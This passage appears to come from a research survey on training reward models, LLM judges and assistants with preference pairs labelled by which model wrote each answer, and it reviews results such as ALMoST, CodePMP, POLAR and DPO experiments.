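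Reward models trained on code pairs did surprisingly well on the chat section. They may have learned something about what good answers have in common, or they may have learned to tell larger models' writing from smaller models' writing, which would raise the chat score just as much. The best results in *Dr. SoW* were also much higher on ordinary chat than on difficult chat. Neither result shows which explanation is right, so the ordinary chat score is poor evidence for source labels.

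### Ranking models and judging answers

Judges are much better at ranking models than one would expect from their agreement on single answers. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 63 models that had each answered the same 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the 48 judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways: to give a score out of 100, to pick one of five verbal grades, to say whether the answer was good, or to compare it with an answer from an early GPT-4. Gera and colleagues combined each judge's scores into a ranking of the models and compared it with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts.

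The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the voters. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82. Reward models therefore prefer answers from models that people prefer, at least on average and across models that differ widely in strength. But Gera and colleagues didn't compare the judges' rankings with a capability ranking.

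A reward model's accuracy on single pairs did not reliably predict how well it ranked models. Some judges with higher RewardBench accuracy produced worse rankings, and Gao and colleagues found the same mismatch with other data. Gera and colleagues note that developers may have tuned newer reward models to do well on RewardBench. Errors that always favour the same model also don't average out, so a judge that is wrong on only 10% of pairs can put that model several places too high.

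How Gera and colleagues asked for a verdict affected the rankings nearly as much as which language model they asked. Numerical scores and verbal grades generally worked better than comparisons with the early GPT-4's answers, although GPT-4o was an exception. An audit's label agreement may similarly depend on the prompt.

Gera and colleagues also found that some judges are "decisive", meaning they exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. If people prefer model A's answers 65% of the time, a decisive judge might prefer them 80% of the time. The ranking stays the same, but a decisive judge used to audit source labels would agree with 80% of them, while people would agree with 65%.

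A judge may be more decisive than individual voters because it is less erratic, not because it is biased. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to identify the model that voters preferred in 22 of 23 pairings. Samples of human votes needed 50 or more to do this reliably in eight of the pairings. If careless voting lowers the human win rate, the judge's 80% may be closer to the rate that careful readers would produce. A developer can find out only by having careful readers judge some of the pairs.

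In the same study, agreement with voters varied widely between judges. Han and Kim had predicted that the median tau between the judges' rankings of nine models and the voters' ranking would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite reached 0.89, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17. The nine models were closer in strength than Gera and colleagues' 63 models, so they were harder to rank. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that explains its result.

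### Judges that favour their own answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had too little data in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) to determine whether LLM judges favoured their own answers. Later work found clearer signs that they do. In an extreme example from *Decentralized Arena* (2025), Llama 3 70B, acting as the only judge, ranked itself first and a closely related Llama model second. Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that rate, a model whose answers people picked 40% of the time would pick its own answers 68% of the time.

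A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, criticise the usual measure, which subtracts the scores a judge gives to other models from the scores it gives itself, because a good model's answers deserve higher scores. They account for answer quality with separate "gold" judgments. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise the same problem and note that self-preference often grows with a model's size and capability. That pattern could mean that stronger judges are more biased or that their answers are better.

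Comparing judges with human voters on the same answers avoids part of this difficulty. Han and Kim counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, then measured how much more each judge favoured a company's models than the voters did. The table gives the excess for the judge's own company minus the average excess for the other companies:

| Judge | Extra preference for its own company's models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.19 |
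| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.14 |

Judges' preference for their own developer's models can't explain all of this. Haiku, an Anthropic model, marked Anthropic's models down. The definition of self-preference bias in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models more strongly than any Anthropic judge did. Voters had ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, behind a Mistral model, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Those judges may have ranked it higher because they recognised a related model or because they detected strengths that voters missed.

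Some evidence suggests that models prefer their own answers partly because they recognise them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at this, the models' self-preference rose and fell with that ability.

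Self-preference is not an obvious source of bias in the Qwen and DeepSeek audits, because the judge, GPT-4o, belongs to neither model family. In the Orca audit, GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and the chosen answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Any preference for its own family would have led it to confirm too many labels, but it still confirmed only about 54% of them.

### Reward scores and the style of particular models

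Reward models can also respond to which model an answer sounds like. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each language model $m$, they computed how probable it found an answer, then subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

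Here $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under model $m$, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes what is probable under all the models, such as common words. A high value means the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the others. The measure closely resembles $\log p_s - \log p_w$, the score that best fits source labels, except that it compares one model with nine instead of a strong model with a weak one.

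Fein and colleagues then used five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, to score 4,800 answers from 24 language models to real users' prompts. Every reward model's scores correlated with how typical the answers were of particular language models. The rank correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12, ignoring sign. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of how much variance the two sets of ranks share, about 1%. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variance.

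If answers' typicality and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 between them means that the more typical of two randomly chosen answers gets the higher score about 53% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to about 64%. The average effect would hardly change a developer's choice between two answers, but the largest effects are comparable to a 100-point rating gap.

Fein and colleagues call this contamination and suspect that reward models pick up the style of the models that wrote their training data. This is plausible because Llama, Qwen and Gemma answers are common in public preference datasets. But some language models write better answers than others, so an answer typical of a good model may deserve its higher score. The correlations alone can't separate a bias toward a model's style from a preference for better answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that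 style is entangled with content. They reduced some other biases, including a preference for longer or shorter answers, by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. They class sensitivity to model style among the biases that such a simple correction doesn't fix.

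## Reward models trained on pairs from stronger and weaker models

In 2023, as the first stage in building an assistant called ALMoST, Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on source labels and measured how often it agreed with people about answers from other models. This is a more direct test of whether the labels make good training data, which is still unclear when an LLM judge agrees with most of them.

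### Five versions of LLaMA in a fixed order

Kim and colleagues wrote ten requests by hand and had LLaMA-30B generate about 10,000 more. Five versions of LLaMA answered each one. Four used a prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The fifth used a revised prompt whose examples were longer and kept more closely to the request. Kim and colleagues ranked the five versions in advance and used that ranking for every request.

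The last column of the table gives each version's wins in GPT-4's 160 comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

| Rank in the labels | Parameters | Example conversations | Prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3 | Revised | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5 | Ordinary | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3 | Ordinary | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3 | Ordinary | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1 | Ordinary | 12 |

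The two smallest versions did equally well, so labels that ranked the version with three examples above the version with one were close to random. The other differences follow the assumed order, but partly because of which versions the researchers included. The smallest model with the revised prompt did better than the largest with the ordinary one, which contradicts a ranking by size. The training data didn't include this comparison because only the largest model used the revised prompt there.

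Five answers per request make ten possible pairs for each request, or about 100,000 in total. Kim and colleagues trained on 13,687 pairs. If they started from every possible pair, two filters removed about 86%.

The first, called the heuristic filter, discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also kept a pair only if the chosen answer was longer than the rejected answer or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the five answers. The chosen answer could therefore be the shorter of the two, as long as it wasn't unusually short for that request.

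The second filter was another reward model, trained on answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. The researchers kept a pair only when this model's ranking matched the source label. ALMoST therefore does not test source labels alone, because users' votes influenced which pairs stayed in the data.

### Accuracy on human preferences

Kim and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the remaining pairs and tested it on the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic.

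| Training data or rule | Training pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels without the heuristic filter | | 55.5% |
| Always pick the longer answer | none | 59.4% |
| Source labels without the StackExchange filter | | 63.3% |
| StackExchange data only | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Source labels with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| HH-RLHF human labels, single-turn only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
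| All HH-RLHF human labels | 43,835 | 71.8% |

With both filters, source labels worked as well as 11,738 human labels, which would cost about $15,000 at $1.30 each. The human-labelled pairs had an advantage because they came from the same dataset as the test. The source-labelled pairs came from different models and requests, and none contained a longer conversation, although the test included some.

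Kim and colleagues describe their result as 90% of the performance of the reward model trained on all the human labels. That figure is a ratio of raw percentages, and guessing already gets 50%. Source labels gave 70% of the improvement over guessing that human labels gave, and 47% of the improvement over always picking the longer answer.

The filters account for much of the result. Without the heuristic filter, the reward model agreed with people less often than the length rule did. With enough data, purely random label errors shouldn't have this effect. Either many of the errors had something in common, or training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the data was not enough to average them out. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that noisy labels made training unstable.

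The heuristic filter may also have trained the reward model to score longer answers higher. Its length check removed only pairs whose chosen answer was no longer than the rejected one, so the chosen answer was longer in a larger share of the remaining pairs. The revised prompt had the same effect, because its examples were long and the model that used it was always ranked first.

Kim and colleagues argue that the reward model did not simply learn to prefer longer answers, because it beat the length rule by 5.8 percentage points. It must have learned something besides length, but it could still have followed length on most pairs. Its accuracy on the roughly 40% of test pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer would be a better check than its overall accuracy.

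The StackExchange filter added only 1.9 points. A reward model trained on StackExchange data alone was about as accurate as one trained on source labels with only the heuristic filter. With 2,000 test pairs, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of these middle rows is uncertain.

### From the reward model to an assistant

Kim and colleagues next used the reward model for best-of-N sampling. The 30-billion-parameter model with the revised prompt wrote four answers at each turn of a simulated conversation, and the reward model picked one. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of these conversations. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to Alpaca-7B's 54.3% of the time. Without the reward model's selection, the figure fell to 40.0%. Also replacing the revised prompt with the ordinary one lowered it to 15.0%, a larger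 drop than the one from removing selection.

Finally, they used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the resulting model to the fine-tuned version in 37.5% of comparisons, rated 36.3% as ties and preferred the fine-tuned version in the rest. Against Vicuna-7B, an assistant trained on conversations with ChatGPT, the resulting model won 25% of comparisons and tied 25%.

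Reinforcement learning with the reward model made the assistant more popular but reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to 28.9%, compared with 31.5% after fine-tuning and 31.3% for the original LLaMA model. It isn't clear that source labels caused the drop, since Kim and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human labels can have the same effect, particularly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

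### Code pairs as preparation for other labels

Yu and colleagues used source labels in a more limited way in CodePMP. They had a DeepSeek model describe programs from GitHub, then paired a larger model's program with a smaller model's for each description. An LLM judge agreed with the pairs' labels about 75% of the time. The dataset contained 28 million files and 19 billion tokens.

Yu and colleagues first trained a reward model on these pairs, then fine-tuned it on pairs about mathematics or logic that had been labelled for that purpose. The new labels could correct mistakes left over from the source labels. ALMoST's reward model was not trained on any such corrective labels.

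The table compares reward models that had the extra code stage with those that went straight to fine-tuning. The figures are accuracy on pairs kept out of training.

| Test | Qwen2 1.5B, without and with code pairs | Qwen2 7B, without and with code pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.3%, 81.9% | 87.8%, 92.7% |
| Logic (ReClor) | 75.8%, 79.4% | 86.2%, 87.4% |
| Logic (LogiQA 2.0) | 75.4%, 77.7% | 82.6%, 84.4% |

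Mathematics improved most, with the 7-billion-parameter model making about 40% fewer errors. After training on the code pairs, a model with 500 labelled mathematics examples did as well in best-of-N as a model with 40,000 examples and no code pairs. The benefit of the code pairs shrank as the amount of labelled data grew.

Best-of-N is a harder test because a single wrong answer with an inflated score can be chosen over every correct one. Yu and colleagues tried it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Both reward models in the next table had also been fine-tuned on 8,500 code preferences.

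| Programs sampled per problem | Correct without code pairs | Correct with code pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| 32 | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| 256 | 67.1% | 72.0% |

When the reward model was trained without the code pairs, letting it choose among eight or more programs was worse than taking the first one. Adding the pairs made choosing better than taking the first, but the advantage was nearly gone at 256 programs. A larger set of programs is more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores highly.

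The same pattern appeared when a stronger model, Qwen2-Math-7B, wrote the answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. As the number of answers rose from 4 to 256, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 61.4% without the code pairs and from 72.4% to 69.0% with them. Pairs written by two small models therefore helped select answers from a stronger one, but the reward model trained on them could not make good use of hundreds of candidates.

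A simple alternative is to take the most common final answer, which needs no reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, this method got 84.5% right, and the smaller reward model with code pairs got 84.8%. On MATH, the reward model did better by a wider margin, 41% to 37%.

Training on code pairs had mixed effects outside mathematics and logic. The larger reward model's score on the reasoning section of RewardBench rose from 68% to 91%. Its score on the safety section fell from 52% to 49%; code pairs contain no examples of when to refuse a request.

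### Better labels or more training on code

CodePMP trains its reward model with source labels and 19 billion tokens of code, neither of which the comparison model receives. Yu and colleagues note that training on code tends to improve reasoning by itself, so the labels may account for only part of the improvement.

One of their experiments nearly separates the two. CodePMP adds a ranking loss, which uses the source labels, to an ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the chosen programs token by token. Yu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each loss alone. The figures below average their best-of-N results over 32, 64, 128 and 256 samples.

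| Loss during the code stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 83.3% | 35.8% |
| Language modelling only | 82.8% | 37.0% |
| Both | 84.2% | 42.2% |

Training only to predict the larger model's programs worked about as well as training only on comparisons between the larger and smaller models' programs. Adding the comparisons to this language modelling raised accuracy by 5.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K, which is the best available estimate of what the pairs contribute. The MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 problems, and a five-point difference on a set that size is roughly two standard errors.

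Even this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Adding the ranking loss also exposes the model to the smaller model's programs and trains the part of the network that outputs a score. A cleaner control would keep every program and both losses but choose at random which program in each pair counts as better. The difference between that model and the original would be due to the labels. Yu and colleagues report no such experiment.

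Another useful test would reverse every label, so that the smaller model's program always won. The reward model would learn to distinguish the same programs but prefer the wrong ones, and fine-tuning on mathematics might then reverse that preference. If reversed labels helped as much as normal ones, the benefit would come from learning to tell programs apart, and would not depend on assuming that larger models write better programs.

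Some other comparisons by Yu and colleagues suggest that the kind of pair matters. Using the original GitHub program as the chosen answer and a model's attempt as the rejected one worked less well than pairing the two models' attempts, even though the description was written to fit the original program. One possible reason is that human and machine code differ in many superficial ways, so a reward model can separate them without learning much about quality. Pairs built from Reddit and StackExchange also did worse than pairs built from GitHub code, but they differ in subject as well as labelling, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of labelling.

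### Recognising an author without ranking authors

Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. It drops the assumption that one model is better than another.

Each training example has a prompt and three answers. Model A writes two of them, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and model B writes one, $b$. The reward model reads the prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs a score for the candidate. The reference is $a_1$, and training minimises

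$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The loss falls when $a_2$ scores higher than $b$, because $a_2$ comes from the same model as the reference. Models A and B are drawn at random from a large pool, so the loss favors a weak model's answer over a strong model's whenever the weak model wrote the reference.

The argument that gave $\log p_s - \log p_w$ as the best score for source labels also works here. For a large pool of models, the best score is approximately

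$$r(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y) = \log p_{\text{same}}(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}) - \log p_{\text{pool}}(y \mid x) + c(x, y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that the model that wrote the reference would also write $y$, and $p_{\text{pool}}$ is the probability that a random model from the pool would. If the strong model always wrote the reference and the weak model was always B, this would reduce to the score for source labels. When the models are chosen at random, the reward model learns many differences between them but no fixed preference for any of them. It later favors answers that resemble the reference it is given, so a bad reference leads to high scores for bad answers.

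The pool contained 106 finished models and 78 intermediate versions of another model, which together generated 3.6 trillion tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter reward model took about 175 hours on 912 GPUs. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. In this stage, the best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best answer above the worst.

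One of their examples shows how much the reference matters. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as three.

| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, in slightly different words | −1.34 |
| Correct, after spelling out the word | −6.48 |
| Wrong, but otherwise identical to the reference | −9.52 |

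The wrong answer gets the lowest score even though it differs from the reference by only one digit, so the reward model is not just matching words. But the correct answer that shows its working loses more than seven points for departing from the reference, which leaves its score closer to the wrong answer's than to that of the answer identical to the reference. A developer who wants explanations would need reference answers that include them.

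### What recognising authors adds

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on questions with several ranked answers. The model was given the best answer as a reference and had to pick the better of the second and third. The 1.8-billion-parameter version chose correctly 74.0% of the time. Skywork-Reward-27B, a conventional reward model, scored 72.4% without the reference and 70.6% with it. Conventional reward models are not trained to use references, so the comparison reflects how the two models work more than which labels they were trained on.

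The same version scored 66.3% before it was trained on people's rankings, and training on those rankings raised its score to 74.0%. OpenAI's text-embedding model, which only measured how similar each answer was to the reference, scored 65.5%. Recognising authors alone was therefore barely better than measuring general similarity, even with the best answer as a guide.

Pretraining on authorship helped more in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter assistant, with several reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. Its average was 56.5 without reinforcement learning.

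| Reward model | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings with a reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Authorship pretraining, then human rankings with a reference | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Authorship pretraining accounts for about half the total improvement with the smaller reward model and over a third with the larger one. The references, which came from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, can't explain the whole result, because the assistant scored no better than before (56.4) when it was fine-tuned directly on them.

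The comparison has the same weakness as CodePMP's, though. The pretrained reward models were trained on far more text than the others, and there was no control model trained on the same text with random authorship labels.

Dou and colleagues also trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that loss on held-out authorship pairs fell predictably with size:

$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$$

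where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has about 9% lower loss. This is a law about recognising authors, and it doesn't guarantee better judgments of quality. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion versions were about equally good at predicting people's preferences, although the larger one was better for reinforcement learning, by 3.6 points when the assistant was Llama 3.1 8B.

POLAR therefore supports a weaker claim than the one behind source labels. A reward model can learn useful information from the differences between models without anyone deciding which model is better. The method still requires good references and human rankings.

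### Two answers from one author

A developer can remove authorship as a clue by having one model write both answers. But two attempts to answer the same prompt well may be too similar, and labels on very similar pairs tend to be noisy and expensive, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by changing the prompt.

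Their model first answers a user's request normally. It then writes a related request with a different meaning and answers that as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original request. It should be as fluent and carefully formatted as the first, but it addresses the wrong question. Style alone would therefore do little to distinguish the two answers, although the longer instructions used to produce the second could leave some trace.

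Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train an LLM judge, which explains its reasoning before choosing an answer. For 20,582 requests that called for reasoning, they sampled 15 judgments of each pair from Llama 3 70B and kept one that agreed with the label. If none agreed, they dropped the pair, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. They trained the model on the kept judgments, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

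After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%:

| RewardBench section | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 84.2% |
| Safety | 69.2% | 91.5% |
| Reasoning | 78.5% | 81.0% |

CodePMP's pairs had the opposite effect, with large gains on ordinary chat and little or no gain on difficult chat. This fits the idea that pairs written by two different models train a reward model to detect polish, while pairs written by one model train it to check answers against the request. But the Llama judge was already close to perfect on ordinary chat, so it had little room to improve there. In most of the difficult chat pairs, as in the judge's training pairs, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different request, and part of the 25-point gain may come from that resemblance.

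Improvements were smaller on tests that used human judgments. Agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same judge on HelpSteer2's human labels. After one round, it scored 85.6% on RewardBench, against 83.9% for the judge trained with altered requests. After further rounds, the human-label version reached 87.0%, slightly behind the altered-request version. Asking the model to write a bad answer to the original request worked less well than altering the request, giving 80.7% against 83.8% after one round. An answer written to be bad may have obvious faults that real answers seldom have.

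These results don't directly show that pairs written by one model are better training data than pairs written by two. The reward models in ALMoST and CodePMP output only a score, and most were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter assistant that Wang and colleagues started with, which could already judge answers fairly well. A fair comparison would train the same reward model on the same requests, once with a weaker model's answers as the rejected ones and once with answers to altered requests.

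### Training without human labels in 2026

Reward models trained on stronger-over-weaker pairs are hard to find among work from 2026. Researchers are still looking for comparisons that need no human labels, but the closest examples don't rank models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how Fan and colleagues, also in 2026, trained a reward model on ordinary web text. The chosen answer is the real continuation of a passage, and the rejected one is a continuation taken from elsewhere in the same training batch. As with altered requests, the rejected text may be well written but doesn't belong with the prompt.

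*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* extends this approach to models that handle images as well as text. It trains a linear scorer on a model's internal representation and finds that it matters which representation the scorer reads and which comparisons it learns from. Changing the number of training steps, the form of the loss or the optimiser's settings moved the benchmark score by at most 1.4 percentage points. The comparisons determined the direction of the reward. Human labels still played a small part, because the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the model to read.

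## Assistants trained directly on pairs from stronger and weaker models

Several research groups have used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train assistants on pairs of answers from stronger and weaker models, without a reward model. If the assistant improves, the pairs were useful. But improvement is only indirect evidence about whether the stronger model's answers were better, because an assistant can improve without learning to tell the better answer in a pair from the worse one.

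*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often preference-tuned models give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the leading models it tested did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets.

An assistant can be trained successfully and still get a low score of this kind. Suppose it starts with a log-probability of −120 for the chosen answer and −100 for the rejected one, and training lowers these to −125 and −110. The rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by five more than the chosen answer's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. But the assistant still gives the rejected answer about three million times the probability of the chosen one.

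A benchmark score also depends on the prompts, answers and settings used in training, so the most informative experiments change only the labels or only the answers.

### Pairs from GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT

In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 requests, each with answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT. They ranked the three models in that order, based partly on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers.

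The researchers then trained one assistant on each combination of models. GPT-4 compared each assistant's answers with those of a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers.

| Chosen over rejected | How often the judge preferred the stronger source | Trained assistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |

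The assistant trained on pairs with the widest gap in model capability performed best, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these pairs had the fewest wrong labels. But the assistant trained on pairs with the narrowest gap came second. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers in both sets, so their quality may have mattered as much as the gap. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favoured assistants that had learned to write like it.

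Imitating GPT-4's answers also worked well. The model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers reached a win rate of 65.1% after one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-4's answers, and 70.4% when it instead had one pass of DPO on GPT-4's answers over InstructGPT's. Three passes of SFT raised the win rate to 72.8%, and adding a pass of DPO raised it to 77.3%. The contrast with weaker answers therefore helped even after the benefit of imitation had levelled off.

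Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on GPT-4's answers, also gained more from DPO than from further SFT. DPO raised its win rate against ChatGPT to 55%, while more SFT left it at about 50%.

Xu and colleagues also tried narrowing the gap during training, starting with pairs that ranked GPT-4's answers above InstructGPT's and gradually switching to pairs that ranked ChatGPT's above InstructGPT's. This gave a win rate of 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for using the widest gap throughout and 68.8% for the reverse order. Each figure is based on 805 test requests and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On a second set of 218 requests, moving from wide to narrow did much better than the reverse against one opponent (57.4% to 47.4%) but slightly worse against another (71.3% to 74.1%). Together, these results are weak evidence that the order helps.

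The same kind of pairs failed badly as training data for a reward model. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning, the resulting assistant won none of its comparisons. In one example, the assistant was asked to make a vegetable fried rice recipe vegan and produced a string of broken words. The reward model scored this output at 34.6 and a coherent vegan recipe at 22.2. Xu and colleagues think the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

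Their reinforcement learning setup was probably partly at fault. When they repeated the process with two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, the answers stayed coherent, but the assistants still won only 36% of comparisons with their starting model. Even so, a developer who had seen only the DPO results might have concluded that pairs from stronger and weaker models would train a good reward model.

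### Rewritten and revised answers

A year later, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that training an assistant on pairs with a strong model's answers as chosen could make it worse. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, and used its answers to 32,000 prompts as the rejected ones in two sets of pairs.

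In the first set, called "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4 Turbo answered each prompt from scratch. In the second, it improved the assistant's answer with as few changes as possible. For example, when the assistant wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, the revision corrected the number to three and kept the outline of the answer. Both sets use source labels, since GPT-4 Turbo's version is always the chosen one.

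D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these with two sets in which GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two answers was better. Both answers came from the assistant in the first set and from other models in the second.

They trained on each set for 18 passes and tested the assistant after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Before DPO, the assistant scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows how many percentage points DPO added to or subtracted from these scores.

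| Training pairs | June questions, best and mean | August questions, best and mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00, −6.94 | −3.10, −4.40 |
| Minimal revisions | +0.55, −1.68 | +5.05, +2.77 |
| Judged answers from the assistant | +4.00, +0.56 | +5.20, +2.71 |
| Judged answers from other models | +1.10, −0.74 | +4.30, +2.85 |

Choosing the best of 18 results after seeing the scores inflates the reported score for every set. Even with this advantage, the best result in the first row is well below the assistant's starting score.

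With a different training method, APO-zero, the revisions raised the June score by as much as 7.65 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced APO-zero in the same paper. Unlike DPO, it explicitly pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Stronger Preferred pairs still lowered the June score with this method, by at least 1.70 points.

The damage came from training on the contrast between GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the assistant's own, not from GPT-4 Turbo's answers themselves. When the researchers used SFT to imitate the chosen answers from the Stronger Preferred pairs, the June score rose by up to 2.45 points.

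D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame differences between the paired answers that have nothing to do with quality. DPO can lower its loss by learning any difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Most differences between an answer and its minimal revision are improvements. An answer written from scratch may also differ in structure, tone and choice of examples, and the assistant learns to change those as well.

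The amount of shared wording partly supports this explanation. An answer and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% for Stronger Preferred pairs. But the judged answers from other models shared only 18%, and those pairs did far less harm. They were, however, closer than the Stronger Preferred pairs when measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other. Neither measure captures whether a difference is relevant to quality.

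Training on the revision pairs also improved the assistants without teaching them to rank the answers. The trained assistants still gave the original answers higher probabilities than the revised ones.

### Pairs written by two small models

Geng and colleagues, whose theorem about weak teachers appears earlier, had much better results with source labels. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, an assistant that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

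| Preference pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The judged pairs included answers from models with around 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about 10,000 dollars. The best source-labelled pairs matched the judged pairs' result using answers from two small models and no judge. Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with another assistant, OLMo 2 7B SFT, and the source-labelled pairs again did as well as that model's own judged pairs (55.0 and 54.8, respectively).

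The assistant's 0.4-point lead over the one trained on Tülu 3's judged pairs means little. Its score of 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, although Tülu 3's developers also picked the best of several runs. The lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares answers. On the other ten benchmarks, both assistants average 66.1.

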